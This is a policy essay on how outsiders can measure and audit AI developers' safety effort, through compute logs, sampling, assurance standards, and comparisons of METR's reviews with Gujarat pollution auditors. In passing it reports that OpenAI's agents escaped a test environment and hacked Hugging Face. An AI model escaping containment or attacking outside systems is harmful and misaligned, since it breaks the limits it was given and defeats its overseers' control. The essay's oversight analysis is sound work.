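A developer could also report its safety effort under several definitions in the same year. This shows readers how much the reported figure depends on the definition. It can also reveal relabelling, by helping readers tell whether the invented developer has moved 5 units of preference training into "alignment research" without changing the work, or has moved 5 units from frontier training to new alignment research.

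| Definition | Original | 5 units relabelled | 5 units of new safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated safety research only | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| Primary purpose | 12% | 17% | 17% |
| Any safety benefit | 25% | 25% | 30% |

Relabelling preference training as alignment research raises the two narrower figures but not the broadest one, which already included preference training. An auditor who sees this pattern should ask about it, though the company may really have moved people from preference training to alignment research. The check fails if the developer relabels ordinary capability work that none of the definitions included, because all three figures then rise.

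The developer could still put the largest number in its press release and the others in an appendix. Collecting the extra figures takes only a few more labels per project, but it gives auditors more labeling decisions to check.

### Testing time before release

Testing time is the number of days between the end of a model's training and its release. It shows whether testers had a chance to find problems. The release date is public, and a developer can prove that the finished model existed on a certain day by giving an outsider a digital fingerprint of the file.

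Both dates are open to interpretation. Developers often keep adjusting a model while they test it, so a company could call an early version finished and count testing time from then. Releases can also happen in stages. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that OpenAI initially limited the model to businesses, so testing time could end when businesses got access or when everybody did. A stricter measure would end when a company's own staff first used the model for ordinary work, because a model that can hack other systems may be dangerous before any customer uses it.

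The number of days is also a poor measure of the amount of work, since a model can sit untouched for a month and a large team might test another thoroughly in a week. Companies could give a fuller picture by reporting testers' hours and the compute they used, though dates take almost no effort to collect.

### Delayed and shelved releases

A developer that delays a model's release loses revenue and may let a competitor overtake it. Because a delay is expensive to fake, it is a much stronger sign of commitment to safety than a reported percentage of effort spent on safety.

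For example, OpenAI said on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in its coming model, Astra. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company expanded its safety testing and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this possibly the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and its *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level. The release came 27 days after the announcement, but the length of the delay depends on when OpenAI had originally planned to release the model.

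A company can blame safety for a delay that it needed anyway. The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety* reports that Altman postponed an earlier model for "additional safety tests" after its release had already slipped once. Safety may well have been the whole reason, since OpenAI could not have recalled the model once people had downloaded it. But an outsider cannot tell whether the engineers also needed more time.

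Delays can also bring benefits that offset the losses they cause. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, called OpenAI's effort legitimate in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), and argued that even more of its researchers would leave without a pause. If he is right, the pause was partly a way to keep staff.

More fundamentally, a delay often means something has gone wrong. Deepa Seetharaman reported on 1 September that OpenAI had paused much of its model development for two weeks after its agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A developer with better security might have had no reason to pause. Ranking companies by their delays would therefore reward some for failing their own tests.

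A delay is better evidence when the company published the standard beforehand and releases the test results that triggered the delay. OpenAI's Critical level comes from its existing safety framework, so the company did not invent the category to explain Astra's delay. Collecting the dates takes little work, but a developer may have only one or two such delays in a year, far too few to show a trend.

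### How the measures compare

The fixed list, restated years and multiple definitions all use the same project records, so a developer that adopts one can add the others with little extra work. All three make relabeling easier to see, but they rely on the developer describing each project honestly in those records. Sampling staff time takes more work, but it is the only measure in the table that checks those descriptions against what people did.

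| Measure | What it captures | How a developer could game it | Cost to collect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety benchmarks with little or no positive link to capability | Some results of safety work | Train for the test, or choose a flattering benchmark or formula | Low to moderate |
| Sampled staff time | What researchers worked on | Describe capability work in safety terms, or assign weaker staff | High, with privacy concerns |
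| Fixed list of activities | Change in spending on the same work | Keep the entry but do the work less thoroughly | Low |
| Restated earlier years | Change that does not come from new definitions | Choose a convenient base year or a high threshold | Low if project records survive |
| Several definitions at once | How far the figure depends on the definition | Publicise only the highest figure | Low to moderate |
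| Testing time before release | Whether testers had time to find problems | Declare training finished early, or leave the model idle | Very low |
| Delayed or shelved releases | Willingness to give up revenue | Blame safety for an ordinary delay | Very low, but cases are rare |

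## Checking a claim against compute logs

Compute is the easiest part of a developer's safety effort for outsiders to check, because chips can be counted and the jobs that run on them leave records. The AI Futures Project's plan for verified compute allocation disclosures, or VCADs, relies on those records. An auditor would have to establish that the logged compute went where the developer says it did and that no compute is missing from the log. The AI Futures Project thinks the basic version would not be reliable if companies had strong reasons to cheat.

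### Why compute is easier to check than other inputs

Compute use is easier to check than researchers' time, because training a frontier model occupies thousands of chips for weeks, while a researcher can spend a morning thinking about safety without leaving any trace. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), compute suits inspection partly because inspectors can measure it, for example in operations per second, and because only a few companies have enough of it to matter. The same document says that inspectors could verify the amount of compute and its allocation now or soon.

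Some laws already rely on compute figures. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) notes that the European Union's AI Act presumes a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. But to apply this rule, a regulator needs only the total for one model, not the purpose of each job.

### Logging every job

*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposed the disclosures as a first step towards slowing AI development. Larsen and Dean set out the details a week later. The company first builds a database with an entry for every job. The table shows six invented entries, slightly simplified from their illustration. A token is a word or part of a word.

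| Type of job | Run by | Chip | Chip-hours | What it processed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | A researcher | GB200 | 96,000 | Training code and a web dataset |
| Customer use | A customer's software | TPU v7 | 310 | 41 million tokens |
| Customer use | A logged-in user | Trainium2 | 0.4 | 52,000 tokens |
| Internal use | An employee's software | H100 | 45 | 6.2 million tokens |
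| Monitoring | The safeguards team | H100 | 8 | 41 million tokens |
| Research and development | A researcher | GB200 | 12,400 | Evaluation code and training environments |

Each entry would also record when the job ran. Monitoring jobs would link to the jobs they watch, so an auditor could confirm that the monitor in the fifth row read the 41 million tokens in the second row. Research jobs would link to any jobs and AI agents they started, and to any agent that started them. AI agents now launch many experiments themselves, and these links would let an auditor trace an unexplained training run to the agent that launched it.

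### Converting different chips to one unit

The six jobs ran on four kinds of chip, made by Nvidia, Google and Amazon. The chips do different amounts of computation in an hour, so Larsen and Dean would convert all the hours into a common unit, such as hours on Nvidia's H100.

Adjusting chip hours for each chip's speed can greatly change safety's share of compute. Suppose a company's safety teams use 1,000 hours on H100s, while everyone else uses 9,000 hours on a newer chip. Safety's share of the raw hours is 10 percent. If the newer chip does the work of two H100s, the share is 5.3 percent, and if it does the work of three, 3.6 percent. OpenAI reportedly gave a safety team the oldest hardware, a problem this adjustment would have exposed.

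No single conversion ratio is right for every job. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, explains that chips that serve customers can't be compared on arithmetic speed alone, because their memory and the connections between them also matter. The same chip might count as two H100s for training and three for inference, so a company could pick whichever ratio suits it. Larsen and Dean want companies to publish their ratios so that readers can try others.

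### Sorting the jobs

AI systems and human reviewers would then classify each job as capability work or something else, using the broad definition that Larsen and Dean favour. A large developer runs too many jobs for people to review them all, but a few jobs may account for most of the compute. In the table, the first row accounts for 88 percent of the chip-hours. People could review the large jobs and leave the small ones to an AI classifier, whose decisions an auditor would need to test.

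The last row could be difficult even for a person, because the same evaluation code can be used to test for danger or to improve a product. The log shows which code and data were used, but the reviewer may still have to ask the researcher what happened to the results.

The classification of monitoring also makes a large difference. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that OpenAI said in August its new safety monitoring adds about 20 percent to compute use. Suppose a company uses 68 units of compute for research and development, 4 for safety research and 64 for capability research, and that the 64 include monitoring at this rate. The monitors then use about 10.7 units. If the company moved them into the safety category, its safety share of research compute would rise from 6 to 22 percent. It could make a good case for doing so, since the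 monitors exist to catch dangerous behaviour, but readers would need a separate line for monitoring to see the change.

The company also has to estimate its idle compute, which includes spare chips, out-of-service chips and new racks not yet in use. Idle chips run no jobs that an auditor could inspect, so the auditor needs other evidence that they were idle. Electricity use is one possibility, because busy chips draw much more power than idle ones.

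### Publishing the split

Larsen and Dean suggest publishing a disclosure every two weeks. The percentages below are illustrative and describe their example company before it slows down. The last column applies them to an invented company with the equivalent of 500,000 H100s for two weeks.

| Use of compute | Share | Million H100-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 107.5 |
| Customer use that feeds back into training | 2% | 3.4 |
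| Other customer use | 19% | 31.9 |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | 6.7 |
| Non-capabilities R&D | 4% | 6.7 |
| Idle | 7% | 11.8 |

Even this short table is ambiguous. Larsen and Dean describe the 2 percent as part of the compute that serves customers, but the shares add up to 100 only if the 2 percent is counted separately from the 19 percent.

The company would publish its percentages and methods, along with possible mistakes, discrepancies the auditor could not resolve, and an estimated error rate. It would also describe a random sample of its non-capability projects. Reports every two weeks would be much harder to time for a favorable moment than a single snapshot like Anthropic's.

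Larsen and Dean want companies to publish the figures in a channel where false statements are punished. They would start with the safety framework that large developers must publish under California's SB 53, and move to financial disclosures or something with similar legal force as soon as possible. They expect chief executives and boards would then check the figures carefully themselves to avoid signing something false.

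### How many projects to sample

Larsen and Dean give the example of describing 30 projects, drawn at random in proportion to the compute they used. A project that used a tenth of the compute has a one-in-ten chance of being picked on each draw, however many small projects there are. This weighting makes sense because relabelling a training run distorts the split far more than relabelling an afternoon's experiment.

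Suppose a fraction *p* of the compute in the non-capability category really went to capability work. The chance that *n* independent draws all miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of drawing at least one misclassified project is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

To make this chance at least 95 percent, the auditor needs ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*) draws, rounded up.

| Compute misclassified | Chance that 30 draws include some of it | Draws needed for a 95% chance |
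|---|---|---|
| 20% | 99.9% | 14 |
| 10% | 96% | 29 |
| 5% | 79% | 59 |
| 2% | 45% | 149 |
| 1% | 26% | 299 |

Thirty draws would probably expose a company that had misclassified a tenth of this compute, but would more likely than not miss one that had misclassified 2 percent. If the company kept misclassifying 2 percent and the auditor drew a new sample of thirty every two weeks, five reports would contain 150 draws, enough for a 95 percent chance of detecting it.

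The table assumes that reviewers recognise every misclassified project they draw. If they recognise only half, an auditor looking for 10 percent misclassification needs 59 draws instead of 29. Reviewers who read only the company's own descriptions might recognise fewer than half, so the auditor should also look at the code and datasets in the log.

Detecting misclassification takes a smaller sample than measuring its rate. If 3 of the 30 sampled projects turn out to be capability work, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 27 percent.

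The published descriptions would also let readers apply their own definitions of safety to the sample. A reader who counted 24 of the 30 projects as safety would estimate that safety made up 80 percent of the category, with a plausible range of 61 to 92 percent. In the example disclosure, that would be about 3.2 percent of the company's total compute. A reader with a stricter definition could get a lower figure from the same descriptions, and both would know why their estimates differed.

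### Looking for compute that is missing

Sampling a log cannot reveal jobs that were never recorded in it. Suppose a company logs 1,000 units of research compute, 60 of them for safety, and reports a share of 6 percent. If it used another 200 units for capability research without logging them, the true share is 5 percent, even if every logged job an auditor samples is correctly classified. Lifland therefore separates checking the compute that auditors can see from checking that the company has no hidden uses of compute. Companies have the same reason to leave out capability work whether they want to look safety-minded or appear to be slowing down.

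An auditor needs evidence from outside the log to check that it is complete. This would include rental contracts and invoices as well as a list of the chips the company has bought. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) distinguishes the compute that developers use from the compute they own, because some developers mainly rent from cloud companies. The auditor could compare the hours covered by the contracts and invoices with the hours in the log.

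An outsider with only published accounts can make a much rougher comparison. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense for the first half of 2026 was $8.945 billion. Even if all of that went on renting chips, it would buy anywhere from 3 to 6 billion chip-hours at the prices Denain and Wu assumed, $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. A company could leave out a great deal of compute and still report a total within that range. An auditor who knew the actual prices could narrow the range considerably, and Epoch AI's independent estimates of each developer's capacity could help catch a very large omission.

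Ideally, auditors would also have technical tools that confirm what a chip has been doing without relying on the company's word. David (in Somerville) (2026) reports in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that these tools are not ready to deploy. He says he is not an expert, and he used AI heavily for the research, but the companies' own plans also rely on people with access. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to systems and data comparable to what its internal risk assessors have. Six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

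### How the method holds up under pressure

Larsen and Dean argue that their basic method is not robust enough to verify an AI slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They list seven kinds of attack, some of which affect what enters the log, while others involve compute outside the company or the way it classifies its work. The last two particularly worry them because a company could drift into them without anyone telling an explicit lie. They would require companies to state in each report that they are not doing these things, so that a company hiding them would at least have to make a false statement. Executives could still lie, and employees could mislead the executives.

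Larsen and Dean think stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent, even under considerable pressure. That would be accurate enough to check a slowdown. If a company reported that 20 percent of its compute went to capability work and the true figure was 26 percent, it would still have cut back a long way from 66 percent. But an error of 6 percentage points would be larger than the entire 4 percent share for non-capabilities R&D in their example. If the error were instead 6 percent of each reported figure, the 4 percent would be off by only about a quarter of a point, and the method would work well for safety too. An auditor of a safety share would have to report the error for that share separately.

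Still, the basic method may be adequate, especially for catching mistakes and casual relabelling, as long as a company that inflates its safety share gains only a better reputation.

The AI Futures Project's earlier *How to pace the US frontier* suggested a way to avoid much of the classification. A company would have to devote a minimum share of its compute to safety research and publish the code and results. Auditors would mainly check that it had published them. A company that used this compute for capability research would pay the full cost but share the benefits with its competitors, so it would have little reason to do so.

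The proposal acknowledges that publication might lead researchers to avoid running safety experiments on the company's best models and code, for fear of leaks. The results could then be less relevant to the systems that matter most. The proposal would allow exceptions for things like code that reveals a model's architecture. It would start with a requirement of perhaps 5 percent, low enough to do little damage if companies managed to spend all of it on capabilities.

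### Secrecy, privacy and cost

Companies can reasonably object that job logs contain trade secrets, such as details of the code and datasets behind a training run. An auditor can keep these details confidential, but the public then has to rely more on the auditor's judgement.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, recently worked under such an arrangement. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's staff spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and examined data on training compute and staffing. METR published its main conclusions, including that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was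 removing information that could help other developers move faster. METR had negotiated the right to say whether its findings depended on redacted material, and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

A compute disclosure should need less redaction than METR's report. The percentages reveal something about a company's strategy, such as how much compute it reserves for research instead of serving customers, but nothing about how to train a model. The sampled descriptions cover only projects that the company says have little effect on capabilities, and companies already publish much work of this kind. If a company insisted on redacting most of its sample, readers would have reason to doubt the classification.

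Customers' privacy is hard to reconcile with a full audit. Some businesses use AI models under an agreement that the developer will not keep their conversations. Larsen and Dean would respect these agreements by logging the model, the chips, the time and the number of tokens, but not the transcript. An auditor could still add up the hours, but would have less evidence that the work was ordinary customer use. This matters because, as Lifland points out, models serving outside customers could do research that goes back to the developer.

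Much of the information needed probably exists already, which would reduce the cost. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, according to Kahn's sources, and Anthropic classified a week's research compute. Keeping a complete log would still require new software and some of the researchers' time. Sampling would cost less. Thirty projects every two weeks come to 780 a year, and at one day per project an auditor would need three or four full-time reviewers, a tiny expense for a company that spends billions on compute.

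Better logs would not help measure safety work that needs hardly any compute. Ten theorists who cost $1 million a year each would add $10 million to a developer's safety effort and almost nothing to the share of its compute that goes to safety. If the developer dismissed them all, an accurate, fully audited disclosure of that share would barely change.

Some capability research also uses little compute. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated the compute used to develop 36 improvements in training methods found in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. Among the improvements that took significant resources, the compute required doubled each year, but Barnett doubts that limiting compute alone would hold back such innovation. A sample weighted by compute will rarely include a small experiment, even one that later makes every large training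 run cheaper.

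## Who checks the figures and who pays them

AI developers have begun to let outsiders check some of what they report, but they still choose who does the checking. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants used to choose and pay their own pollution auditors, who routinely passed plants that broke the law. When researchers took the choice and the payment away from the plants, auditors became 80 percent less likely to report a false pass, and the plants polluted less. METR, the evaluator that has looked most closely at Anthropic's research, took no money from the company, but Anthropic could decide which of METR's evidence the public would read.

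### What an assurance engagement involves

An assurance engagement starts with criteria, which are the rules a company used to calculate its figure. For the share of effort that goes to safety, they would include the definition of safety work, the total used to calculate the share, and the period covered. A practitioner, usually from an accounting firm, gathers evidence such as job logs and invoices, checks the figure against the criteria, and states a conclusion for readers who cannot see the records.

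The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board writes the rules that many firms follow. Its general standard, ISAE 3000, covers almost anything except past financial accounts, and firms have long used it for sustainability reports. In November 2024 the board issued ISSA 5000, a standard specifically for those reports. It applies to reporting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026, so the first full calendar year it covers is 2027. The board did not write either standard for AI, but ISAE 3000 is general enough to cover a safety share.

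Auditors look for material errors, which are errors large enough to influence the people who use the report. They set the threshold in advance, and a careless choice could make the check worthless. Suppose a developer reports that 60 of its 1,000 units of compute went to safety. If the threshold is 5 percent of all compute, the auditor would tolerate an error of 50 units, so the true share could be anywhere from 1 to 11 percent. The tolerated error falls to 3 units if the threshold is 5 percent of the safety figure.

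An auditor can give reasonable or limited assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor tests enough to state that the report is correct in all material respects. For limited assurance, the auditor does less, mostly asking staff questions and looking for figures that seem odd, and states only that nothing came up to suggest a material error. An auditor giving limited assurance on a safety share might ask how the company sorts its computing jobs. For reasonable assurance, the auditor would also have to re-sort a good number of them.

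Neither kind of assurance protects readers from a poor definition. Both standards require suitable criteria, including relevance and neutrality, so an auditor should refuse a definition that counts unrelated costs, such as office coffee, as safety spending. But the invented developer with a budget of 100 units could report 5 percent or 25 percent, and an auditor could give reasonable assurance on either figure if the developer followed its published definition. A reader who knew only that an auditor had approved the 25 percent figure would know very little about how much safety research the developer does.

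### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Under a court-ordered scheme dating from 1996, Gujarat's more polluting plants had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each plant picked its auditor and negotiated the fee, so an auditor who reported a violation could expect to lose the client.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator's help. They randomly chose 233 of 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat to follow new rules for two years, while the rest carried on as before. Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random instead of letting it choose one, and a central pool paid every auditor the same fixed fee. Engineers repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings, measuring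 the same pollutant, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings had been accurate.

The engineers also re-measured pollution at plants under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 7 percent of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine dust in chimney smoke, but the engineers found that 59 percent did. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, much as Chinese companies' research spending clustered just above the tax threshold.

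Under the new rules, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it was really above it. Some auditors worked for plants in both groups at the same time and reported more truthfully only where the new rules applied, so they evidently already knew how to measure pollution.

The plants then reduced their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. The largest cuts came from the worst polluters, probably because the regulator reserved its heaviest penalties for extreme violations and could now see who was committing them.

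The experiment changed the selection, the payment and the re-checking together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. A chimney is also easier to re-check than a research project. A second engineer can measure the same dust, and a large gap between the two readings usually means that one is wrong. But two honest reviewers with all the records could still disagree about whether an interpretability project is safety work.

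### Inspectors of supplier factories

Who pays also seems to matter when big brands send inspectors to their suppliers' factories. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 of these inspections, which look for problems such as unsafe buildings and child labour. Inspectors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the inspection than when the buyer did. They also reported fewer when they had less training, and when one of them had inspected the factory before.

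These inspectors were not assigned at random, so some of the differences may come from the factories rather than the inspectors. For example, a factory that pays for its own inspection could be better run than one whose customer insists on paying. The result on training is still a useful warning, because an auditor with no ties to an AI developer could miss relabelled capability research if they don't know what capability research looks like.

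### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is the best example so far of outsiders comparing a developer's claims with its internal research records, though it was not about safety spending.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's effort was equal to about two and a half people working full time from 12 August to 29 October. METR interviewed about 15 of Anthropic's staff. It called its access "unprecedented" in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). The access included benchmark scores for unreleased models, forecasts for a future model, and figures on the compute used for each kind of training.

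Anthropic could still refuse individual requests. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says METR did not try out the unreleased models and had not asked to.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main evidence was an index that combines many benchmark results into one score. Anthropic's scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but METR got figures between 1.1 and 2.9 with other reasonable methods, and 1.4 when it included other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to AI.

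Private access mattered in one case. In the public version of its August 2026 Risk Report, which assesses the dangers of its own models, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two in the private version and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public sentence was defensible, but it gave a different impression from the private version, and an outsider could have known this only by reading both.

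METR has also disagreed with Anthropic openly. In May, METR (2026) accepted the company's conclusion that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but found the evidence in the company's report inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published with the November assessment, METR agreed that the danger from the models Anthropic had in July was low. But it thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

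The assessment could also have tested Anthropic's claim that about 6 percent of its R&D compute went to safety. Bot Mutiny reports that METR planned to check how the company divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but that Anthropic dropped this part midway, before METR reached any conclusion. Bot Mutiny gives no reason. Anthropic may have run out of time, or found the records too messy to share. Whatever the reason, an auditor is in a weak position if its client can cancel part of the audit, because the client may see whether the evidence is unfavorable before deciding whether to cancel.

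### How critics answered

Some critics disputed the finding itself. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argued that AI accounted for less than half of the speed-up. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but Tadepalli pointed to R&D compute more broadly, which researchers need to test their ideas. A company whose researchers get more done has good reason to give them more chips. Tadepalli used a formula in which

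software progress is proportional to (research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

With this formula, doubling both inputs doubles progress, but doubling only labour multiplies it by 2^0.55, or about 1.46. So if AI doubled the effective labour and Anthropic also doubled its R&D compute, AI alone would explain a little under half of the gain. AI arguably deserves some credit for the extra compute too, if the company bought it because AI had made its researchers more productive. Outsiders could settle how much credit AI deserves more easily if they could see the compute records.

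They cannot, because of Anthropic's redactions. The chair of a British parliamentary committee wrote to Anthropic about the redactions on 27 November. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not give the committee the unredacted report. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing. Mowshowitz suggested that the US Congress subpoena the company, an idea from the journalist Kelsey Piper.

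Others doubt that METR is independent enough. Several weeks before the assessment came out, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was not. Gyges pointed to METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have close friends at AI companies and that it shares a building with some of those companies' employees. An accountant with such ties would probably have to step aside. METR also had only about 35 employees, while Anthropic had thousands, and Anthropic could end METR's access at any time.

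Gyges also objected that METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which would otherwise cost a lot. In the Anthropic assessment, METR used the models mostly to analyse data. That seems fairly harmless, like an accountant using a desk in the client's office. Free use for METR's other research would be closer to a payment, because METR would lose something it valued if it fell out with the company.

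A more ordinary conflict of interest came up during the work because one member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. This will probably happen again, since the people best able to assess a frontier developer are also people it would like to hire.

METR's public disagreements with Anthropic are good evidence that it doesn't simply approve whatever the company says. They are weaker evidence that METR doesn't hold back criticism to keep its access to companies. According to Bot Mutiny, METR itself noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access.

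### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic wants to make this kind of access permanent. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised embedded evaluators ongoing, employee-like access and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that the team's six members have company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices.

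Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and with the consulting firm Accenture. It was in early talks with Hugging Face, the platform that OpenAI's agents had hacked. Anthropic writes that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate.

These terms are better than some earlier ones. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written for METR under an older agreement. The reviewers saw only Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have stopped them from publishing, though it made no redactions. A veto is worse for the public than a right to redact because it could let a company hide a critical review completely. In the November assessment, METR could at least reveal that Anthropic had removed evidence.

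A team that works at the company for months should get much better at telling safety research from capability research. A visitor sees only a job's name and its code, but someone who attends the meetings may know what the researchers plan to do with the results. However, embedded evaluators also get to know the people they assess and may become less strict with them. The factory inspectors who had visited before found fewer problems. METR could reduce this risk by rotating its staff, though each newcomer would have to learn how the company works.

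METR is less independent of Anthropic than a bank supervisor is of a bank. Anthropic chose METR and can end the arrangement, while a bank supervisor works for the government and the bank cannot dismiss them.

METR's work at OpenAI was much briefer. After the Hugging Face hack, two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, spent six days on site, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. They took no payment, and OpenAI could redact non-public information. The investigation covered events from 26 June to 13 July. It did not cover earlier episodes during training or OpenAI's own investigation of what had gone wrong.

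### Graded audits and the White House deadlines

An independent assessment can take six days or eleven weeks, so readers need to know how thorough it was. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels. At the lowest, an auditor examines a particular system for a limited time and takes much of what the company provides on trust. At the highest, auditors check continuously, using methods that should work even if the company tries to deceive them. A safety share could be published with its assurance level, much as sustainability reports carry limited or reasonable assurance.

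In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worried that people were discussing auditing before the science could support it. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model would try to escape human control, and companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could test. Cotra thinks researchers need to see and debate the evidence itself before anyone can write good standards.

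This is a strong objection to certifying that a model is safe. It applies much less to verifying a safety share, since an auditor can find out whether a company used a million chip-hours on the projects it listed. But the lack of a common definition of safety work is a similar problem, and people outside the companies can hardly agree on one without seeing examples of that work.

The US government has set deadlines for carrying out the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that six companies signed in September. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December 2026, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls, the procedures a company uses to keep its own staff within the rules, are due by 31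 January 2027.

The auditors are thus supposed to be in place a month before the standards are due. That may be harmless, because a new auditor will need some weeks to learn how a company works. But a company that chooses its auditor first could pick a firm that suits its present controls, and then have little reason to replace it if the standards require other skills.

Each company will hire its own auditor, as Gujarat's plants did under the old rules. Financial audits work this way too, but accountants face professional discipline and lawsuits if they sign false accounts, and inspectors review their files. AI auditors don't yet face comparable checks. The deadlines also don't commit any company to let its auditor check how it divides its compute, so all six could meet them without anyone examining the share that goes to safety.

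### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators depend on a company's employees as well as its documents, since employees know which records matter. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information (Associated Press, 2026: *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

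The three disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was part of the job. The three wrote in a letter that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals may have discouraged other staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

The public cannot tell which account is right, because it has not seen the investigation or what the researchers told METR. OpenAI has real secrets, and giving an evaluator access does not permit every employee to share everything. Both accounts could also be partly true, since someone could break a confidentiality rule while giving an evaluator what it needed.

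Other employees may become more careful in either case. For example, if an auditor asks whether the results of a hacking test went into training the next model, a researcher who remembers the dismissals might refer the auditor to the legal department, which would probably give a narrower answer a week later.

A company could prevent much of this by writing rules for what staff may tell its evaluators and promising not to punish anyone who follows the rules. The evaluators would have to keep what they hear confidential, so employees could speak more freely to them than to the press. The company would also need to give the evaluators a copy of the rules, so that they could tell whether a silent employee knows nothing or isn't allowed to answer.

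### Adapting the Gujarat rules to AI

The table sets METR's two engagements beside the old and new rules in Gujarat.

| | Access | Payment | Selection | Re-checking | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old rules | Visits to the plant | By the plant | By the plant | Little or none | Auditor reports to the regulator |
| Gujarat, new rules | Visits to the plant | From a central pool | At random | A random fifth of readings | Auditor reports to the regulator |
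| METR at Anthropic | Internal data and interviews, for 11 weeks | None, but free use of models | Anthropic invited METR | No known second team | Anthropic could redact, and METR could say so |
| METR at OpenAI | Six days on site | None | OpenAI let METR in | No known second team | OpenAI could redact |

METR's engagements improve on the old Gujarat rules in how auditors are paid, but have the same weakness in how auditors are selected and their work re-checked. Random assignment would be difficult because few organisations could audit a frontier developer, and some of those few have close ties to one. A public body could still keep a list of qualified auditors, exclude those with conflicts of interest and choose at random from the rest.

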